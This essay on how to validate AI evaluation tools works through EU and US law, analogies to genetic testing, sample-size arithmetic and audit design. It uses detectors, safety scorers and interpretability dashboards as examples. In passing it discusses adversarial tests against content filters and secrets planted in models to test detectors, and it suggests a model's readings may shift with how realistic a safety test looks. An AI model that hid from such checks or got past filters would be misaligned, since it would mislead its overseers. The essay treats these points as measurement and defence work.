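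**The detector.** The Act's list includes systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", as Media & Learning (2026) quotes it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) say that this covers software that watches students for signs of cheating in exams, but not software that compares homework with a database of existing texts, because nobody monitors students live while they do homework. A detector doesn't use such a database, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

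Another item on the list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A vendor could argue that a detector evaluates who wrote an essay, not what the student learned. That argument is weaker if the school gives a zero to any essay the detector scores above a certain threshold.

Even in an exam, the detector might be exempt. In one of the draft's examples, a proctor already suspects a student and uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The European Commission would exempt this use because the AI only improves on a judgment a person has already made. The tool's PPV should be higher here, since cheating is presumably more common among students a proctor suspects. But the exemption would free a tool whose result could settle the case from the accuracy requirements. The vendor would still have to document why it thinks the exemption applies.

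The European Commission says these draft guidelines from May 2026 aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

A guard classifier doesn't count as high-risk biometric categorization just because it scans text for illegal content, according to Hogan Lovells' summary of the draft guidelines. It could still be high-risk as a safety component, for example if it blocks dangerous advice inside an app that is a medical device.

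The new ban on intimate images comes closest to requiring proof that a filter works. If people could foreseeably use an image generator to undress someone in a photo, its provider must have adequate safeguards to prevent it. The European Union gives content classifiers and filters as examples, and says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse. This duty falls on the image generator's provider, not the filter's vendor. The provider would be wise to ask the vendor for results from tests that deliberately try to get past the filter, because a filter that scored well only on published prompts would be a poor defense.

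The AI Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and most free and open-source systems that aren't high-risk. In the US, a free dashboard that calls its labels experimental has made few claims that the FTC could challenge. But if another company put the same labels into a paid compliance product, the FTC could demand evidence for that company's claims. In the EU, the company would need to meet the high-risk accuracy rules only if its product was itself high-risk. If it supplied the product as a component of another company's high-risk system, it would have to agree to share information about the product with that company. The people who wrote the labels would have no obligations to either company.

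**The health app.** An app that diagnoses patients faces the strictest rules of the four. EU medical device law already requires clinical evidence, and an outside body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act's requirements for such products start in August 2028. A wellness app built on the same model needs much less evidence in the US, even though users may ask it the same medical questions.

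## What a validation standard should require

Neither US nor EU law specifies what a vendor must measure to show that a detector or a feature dashboard works. Genetics has more developed rules for this. Some of them would work well for AI tools, but others rely on facts about DNA that aren't true of AI models.

### How far the comparison with genetics holds

The comparison holds best for how errors reach people. In both fields, one organization releases data with a disclaimer and another builds a product on it, which then contains the same errors, sometimes without the disclaimer. In both, when a finding is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false positives. It also makes as much sense to check a result with a better method before making a misconduct charge as it does before surgery.

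Polygenic risk scores resemble some AI tools even more closely than BRCA tests do. In *The Regulation of Polygenic Risk Scores*, Park and Cohen (2024) explain that such a score adds up the effects of thousands of genetic variants or more, most of which matter very little alone. The result has no unit and only places a person relative to other people. Experts disagree about how to calculate it, and its usefulness varies by trait. Scores explain about 3% of the variation between people in depression and about 10% in educational attainment. AILuminate's grades similarly combine thousands of labels into a rating relative to a reference system, with cut-offs that others might have set differently. A laboratory can check a BRCA result by looking for the variant, but a polygenic score or a safety grade doesn't correspond to any single fact, so a regulator has to ask whether the number supports the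 claim.

The comparison with genetic testing is weakest on the reference standard. Detectors and safety scorers have a usable one, but tools that read a model's internals have no equivalent of DNA sequencing to check their results against. Because software can copy a model's activations exactly, nearly all of these tools' errors are in the interpretation, whereas a DNA chip sometimes misreads the DNA itself.

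DNA also stays the same, so a laboratory can repeat a test years later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tried to repeat an audit of language models after one year. The models had to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Providers had since retired two of the four models audited in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the interface Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Every model showed this preference every time, so the old audit's finding of bias still held, but its results were out of date on which models were in use and how biased they were.

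Training a model on a scorer's results can make the scorer's error rates out of date. A standard for AI tools therefore needs private test material and frequent retesting. These matter much less in genetics, because a test result doesn't change the person's DNA.

AI researchers have an advantage over geneticists because they can copy a model, scramble one part of it and see what happens as often as they like, which geneticists can't do with a patient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that few sciences have such complete access to what they study or can build control versions so easily.

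### A stated claim and use

The standard should first require the vendor to state in writing what the tool detects, on what material, and what the user should do with the result. Without this, nobody can say which error rates matter. "Detects AI writing" is too vague to test. A usable claim would be that the tool estimates whether a model wrote most of an English essay of at least 300 words by a secondary school student, so that a teacher can decide whether to talk to the student.

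A precise claim also makes it easier to notice when the evidence supports a different claim. *Dead Salmons* lists this mismatch as a separate kind of failure, which more data won't fix. For example, researchers may show that they can detect a concept in a model's activations, then report that the model uses the concept.

The vendor doesn't have to wait until experts agree on a method. Park and Cohen argue that disagreement over how to calculate polygenic scores isn't in itself a reason to keep them off the market, because a regulator should look at what a product does, what its maker claims and what risks it poses. Researchers similarly disagree about whether SAE features or neurons are better, and a dashboard could use either if the vendor's claim about the dashboard proves correct.

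A vendor could still choose a claim that its tool satisfies and then sell the tool for other uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has picked. The paper is about companies that build the most capable models, but its advice applies equally to companies that sell detectors. The standard should also cover any use that the vendor can see its customers making, even if the official claim leaves it out.

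### Something to check the tool against

Where a reference standard exists, the vendor should use it. For a safety scorer, that standard is a set of labels from people who apply written criteria without seeing the tool's verdict or one another's labels. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that explicit criteria let researchers trace a disagreement to particular texts, and that validation shouldn't assume the humans are right when they disagree with the AI, since both are fallible. Someone should therefore recheck the cases where the scorer and the labels disagree, along with some where they agree. If only disagreements are rechecked, every correction will improve the scorer's result, and errors the scorer shares with the labelers will go unnoticed.

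Tools without a reference standard need three substitutes, because each has a weakness that the others partly cover. One is a random baseline. *Dead Salmons* points out that many baselines need little compute, since shuffling the labels or scrambling one layer's activations requires no retraining and at most one run of the model. But the paper calls beating a random model a low bar.

Another substitute is a set of known answers, such as secrets that researchers have trained into a model. The vendor can use these to measure how often the tool finds what is there, although a planted secret may be easier to find than a natural one. The third substitute is a manipulation test, in which researchers change something that should affect the tool's reading, such as how realistic a safety test looks, and check that the reading changes with it. Even if a verbalizer passed all three checks, its error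 rate in everyday use would still be unknown. Its vendor should claim only that it finds a certain share of planted secrets of a certain kind.

### Error rates from the place of use

The vendor should report sensitivity and specificity, with uncertainty intervals, on the kind of material its customers have. Guards and detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar text than on text their makers chose, so figures from other material aren't enough. Fiedler gives a checklist for LLM judges that would suit most safety scorers. A report should state whether the rates are raw or corrected, how many labeled examples the correction used, and whether those examples came from the same model. It should also state which sources of random variation the interval covers, since an interval can include sampling error but leave out the judge's inconsistency. Lee and colleagues propose a way to allocate labeling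 that narrows the interval.

These figures have to describe the whole tool. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from another company labels this a crisis, an open model writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report. Each component may have done its job, but together they turned a moment of stress into a workplace case. Testing the parts separately would miss this, and testing only the finished chatbot might not show which part to fix. The paper offers research directions more than a ready method, but a vendor can at least measure errors at the end of the chain and keep records of what each part did.

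#### How many cases it takes

Suppose a scorer's true specificity is exactly 99%. The chance that it gets through n independent harmless answers without a false alarm is 0.99^n. To support a claim that specificity is above 99%, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

A tester needs 299 harmless answers without one false alarm to support a specificity above 99% at 95% confidence. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the formula behind this figure for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut called the "rule of 3", which puts the upper limit of the error rate at 3 divided by the number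 of answers tested. By this rule, the tester needs 300 answers.

The table shows the numbers for other targets. The last column assumes that the scorer's specificity equals the target, that the scorer catches 90% of harmful answers, and that 1% of answers are harmful.

| Specificity to support | Harmless answers needed, no false alarms | Needed if there is one false alarm | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
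| 95% | 59 | 93 | 15% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 90% |

Even a scorer that passes the 299-answer test may be wrong about half the time when it flags something.

Good tools can also fail this test. A scorer with a true specificity of 99.5% would get through 299 answers without a false alarm only 22% of the time, and one with 99.9% would fail about a quarter of the time. A vendor that believes in its product should plan a bigger test that allows for a few errors. Vendors can also get a bad tool through by repeating the test. A scorer with a specificity of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts on fresh material. The standard should therefore require vendors to register the size of each test before running it and to publish every attempt.

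The answers must also be independent. Fifty answers to each of six prompts would make 300, but if the scorer's errors depend on the prompt, those 300 would give little more information than six independent answers.

#### What the user should see

The user needs the PPV at a realistic rate of true cases. A vendor can't know this rate for every customer, but it can publish a table like the one above and help each customer find the right row. According to Park and Cohen, geneticists want tools that translate a polygenic score into a patient's chance of getting the disease within a certain time, because research suggests that patients understand this better than a comparison with other people. A safety scorer could likewise display "about 15 of 100 flags like this are correct" instead of "risk score 0.87".

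Each result should also list the groups of people the tool has been tested on. The FDA required 23andMe to state which ethnic groups a test for one genetic variant was most relevant to. A detector could similarly show a teacher a notice that nobody has tested it on second-language writers.

### Retesting after a change

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and they can rely on each audit for up to a year. Facchini found that model providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model, and that they missed their own deadline in both cases where this could be checked. An annual audit can therefore describe a model that has since been changed or retired. Facchini recommends requiring a new audit whenever the model changes, and requiring providers to announce changes and include a version record in every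 response so that customers can tell when the model has changed.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine occasional thorough reviews with smaller ones after major changes and automated monitoring in between. For a downstream tool, the changes that matter are a new version of the tool, a new version of the model it reads, a change in what customers use it on, and any training of the model on the tool's results.

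A full validation after every small update would be too expensive. Park and Cohen describe an approach the FDA had proposed for medical AI that keeps learning, in which the maker says in advance what it expects to change and how it will test each change. They also discuss a proposal for the FDA to keep its own artificial test set, with 1,000 genetic cases that experts wrote by hand. Somebody could keep a similar private test set for detectors or safety scorers, but would need to replace it regularly because vendors would learn from their results and new models write differently.

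### Access, confirmation and error reports

Outsiders should be able to test the tool on material the vendor hasn't seen and publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Most detectors and scorers don't need such elaborate audits. A tester with an ordinary account, a good set of labeled texts and legal protection for honest research could measure most of what matters.

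Some secrecy is legitimate, as with MLCommons's ensemble. Neumann and Singh note that revealing safety instructions can help attackers. A trusted tester can still test a secret tool by sending it texts and receiving its verdicts, without seeing the models that produce those verdicts.

Somebody should confirm a tool's result by other means before anyone suffers a serious consequence from it. The law professor Barbara Evans, in *The Streetlight Effect* (2020), explains why this can fail even in medicine. A patient's insurer may refuse to pay for the confirmatory test, which leaves the doctor with only the unreliable result. Doctors also have no agreed standard for following up a worrying result in somebody without symptoms. A rule that only requires confirmation would probably fail in schools for the same reasons. The standard has to specify what counts as confirmation, who does it and who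 pays. A second detector shouldn't count unless tests have shown that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Finally, people need a way to report errors, even if they never bought the tool, as is the case for students. The vendor should keep the text, result and version number for each report so that it can reproduce the problem. Reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they are a poor way to estimate how common errors are because misses that nobody notices go unreported.

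### One safety scorer from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a week. The chain wants to buy the scorer from the earlier calculations, which catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, though the chain doesn't know these rates yet. All the numbers are invented.

The vendor and the chain agree on a claim: the scorer flags English answers that break the chain's written policy on medicines, so that a pharmacist can read them. Three pharmacists serve as the reference standard. They label answers separately, without knowing which ones the scorer flagged.

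In a trial week, the scorer flags 585 answers. The pharmacists read all of them and find 90 harmful, so the PPV is 15%, with an interval of roughly 13% to 19%. They also read 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and find one harmful. That suggests the scorer missed about nine in the whole week, for a sensitivity of about 91%. But because this estimate relies on a single missed case, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to almost 100%. The estimate of specificity is much more precise, at 95% give or take half a point.

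The chain could narrow the interval for sensitivity by reading thousands more unflagged answers, or the pharmacists could collect 200 harmful answers from other chatbots and past incidents. If the scorer flags 180 of them, its sensitivity on that set is 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 93%. This estimate is more precise but less relevant, since the collected answers may be more obviously harmful than the chatbot's own. The vendor should report both figures.

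Reading 585 randomly chosen answers would have found about six harmful ones, so the scorer makes the pharmacists' reading about 15 times as productive. This is good evidence for the agreed use but not for automatic blocking, which would withhold 495 harmless answers a week. The vendor could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then have to measure sensitivity again. Even a test with no false alarms on 299 harmless answers wouldn't show that most blocked answers were harmful.

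Two months later the chatbot's developer replaces the underlying model. The chain runs the scorer on 300 new answers and has a pharmacist label them. It should expect about 15 false flags. If there are 30, specificity has almost certainly fallen, and the earlier figures no longer apply. The chain would miss this if the developer didn't announce the change.

An outside tester withholds some of the labeled answers so the vendor can't tune the scorer to them. A pharmacist reads each flagged answer before the chain contacts the customer, and customers and staff can report bad answers that the scorer missed. The screen shows the pharmacist that about 15 in 100 flags are correct. Pharmacists may become careless by the 50th false alarm, so the chain should occasionally insert an answer it knows to be harmful and check whether they notice.

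### Asking less of a research dashboard

Demanding all this of a free website for researchers would be unreasonable. Evans points out that even wrong genetic results can be useful for comparing testing methods. Park and Cohen also want the requirements to depend on the risk. They contrast a consumer test that claims to predict autism with software that adds polygenic scores to a patient's medical record for doctors to consult.

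| Use | What to require |
|---|---|
| Researchers look for ideas | A stated purpose, a random baseline, warnings beside the results and a way to report errors |
| A person reads whatever the tool flags | Also error rates and PPV on the customer's material, and retesting after changes |
| The tool blocks things automatically | Also tests against people who try to get past it, and a way to appeal |
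| The result can cost someone a degree, a job or their health | Also an independent test before use, results for different groups, and confirmation by other evidence |

A tool's row depends on how it is used, so the same tool can appear in several rows. If a company takes labels from a research website and uses them to approve a model for hospitals, the company should have to meet the bottom row's requirements, but the researchers who wrote the labels should not.

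### Who should require the evidence

Evans's title refers to a drunk man who drops his key across the street but looks for it under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Evans argues that regulators can make the same mistake by using whichever law is handy, or by giving the job to a respected agency that has no power over the people causing the harm. Using an existing law or agency is sometimes reasonable, though, because existing agencies have trained staff and predictable habits, and new ones are hard to get rid of. Evans concludes that Congress's decision to put genetic data under the existing medical privacy law was probably the only workable option.

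Advertising law is the easiest place to look for rules on AI tools, but the FTC has little authority over a university that punishes a student because of a detector's score.

**Review before sale.** An accused student can't avoid a bad detector by buying a better one, and a correction may come after the student has lost a place at university. Only review before sale can stop a bad tool before it harms anyone. Park and Cohen add that by demanding evidence, the FDA can influence what companies research. They want consistent treatment of all products that use polygenic scores, some of which now escape review because companies label them wellness products. Clear rules would also help honest developers. In an earlier study that Park and Cohen quote, one developer of a genetic interpretation tool complained that without a policy "you have to guess".

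The main objection is the workload. Park and Cohen expect that the FDA would have to review polygenic scores separately for each disease or trait, at considerable cost. AI tools are more varied than polygenic scores and change more often, which would make many approvals out of date within months. Outside laboratories could do some of the testing, but they would first have to be set up.

Evans warns that if the FDA calls interpretation software a medical device, US courts will probably treat it as a product, and its maker could be liable for a defect however careful the maker was. A doctor who interprets the same data is liable only for negligence. Evans searched 2,845 pages of transcripts from FDA workshops on gene sequencing and found no mention of product liability. This is a good reason to consider liability before extending device rules to every health chatbot, though some people would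 welcome stricter liability. Review before sale seems worthwhile for a small number of dangerous uses but hard to justify for the rest.

Under an evidence-on-demand approach, companies can sell what they like but must produce their evidence when a regulator asks. This covers thousands of products at little cost and doesn't delay useful ones. It also suits tools that change often, since the regulator can ask about the current version. The approach as it exists now has two large gaps. It covers only what a vendor claims, and regulators usually ask for evidence only after people have relied on the product. Lawmakers could narrow both gaps by requiring evidence for any use that a vendor promotes or knowingly supports, and by making vendors publish it. Regulators could then test a random sample of products each year instead of waiting for complaints.

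**Voluntary certification.** *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that a certificate reassures buyers and investors, and lets regulators in different countries rely on the same accredited tester even if their laws differ. A detector company with customers in 30 countries would presumably prefer one good test to a separate test in each country. Certification can also start before legislators agree on rules.

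But a certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports, from pilots and interviews, that current standards were inconsistent and largely private. The worst vendors also have the least reason to apply for certification, and companies may look for a lenient certifier. Certification would work better if large buyers required it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require it when they buy frontier AI, and propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

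Evans provides the best argument for open access with warnings, although Evans doesn't hold that position in its pure form. Low-quality genetic data has many harmless uses. Serious physical harm, such as unnecessary surgery, usually requires a doctor to act on a result without confirming it. Evans therefore wants more regulation at the point of care, alongside controls on what laboratories release. By the same reasoning, people should be free to run a detector on anything they like, but universities should face strict rules about how they use the score.

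This argument is persuasive for detectors but less so for other AI tools, because there may be no trained professional to review the result before it causes harm. A guard classifier blocks a request by itself, and a distressed teenager may read a therapy bot's answer alone. Even where there is a professional, many institutions have treated detector scores as evidence despite the vendor's warnings. Warnings are enough for a research dashboard, but a university needs an enforceable rule.

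*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a more general objection, that licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing all fit AI badly. This is probably right about certifying a general-purpose model as safe. It is less convincing for a tool with one narrow claim. For example, three pharmacists can check in a few weeks whether a tool finds answers that break a pharmacy's policy.

### Who pays, and what the model's developer owes

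The pharmacy trial wouldn't be very expensive. If three people each read all 1,785 answers at a minute per answer, they would need about 90 hours in total. A large chain can pay for that much staff time, but a small school might not be able to run a similar trial of a detector.

The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to pay for the general test, since it profits from the product, and for each customer to pay for a check on its own material. Small customers with similar material could share a check. But a tester paid by vendors may want to please them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they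 audit. One option would be for vendors to pay into a common fund and be assigned testers at random.

Whether the model's developer shares responsibility is a harder question. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the final user may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it arises only when several companies' products interact. The paper suggests that anyone who helps create a risk should share in the accountability. European law is moving this way. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable. That paper also argues that owning a finished system doesn't make a company responsible for layers it can't control.

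The objection is that a developer can't foresee everything other people build. Google didn't write the labels that Neuronpedia shows for Gemma, so it would be unfair to blame Google for errors in them. If developers were liable for other people's tools, they might stop releasing their models, which would make independent testing much harder.

A fair standard would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor should answer for the tool's readings, and the customer for how it uses them. A developer that sells access to a model should give notice of changes, identify the version in every response, keep old versions available long enough for others to retest, and share known faults with companies that build on the model. A developer that releases a model for download should have fewer duties, because customers can keep using the copy they tested.
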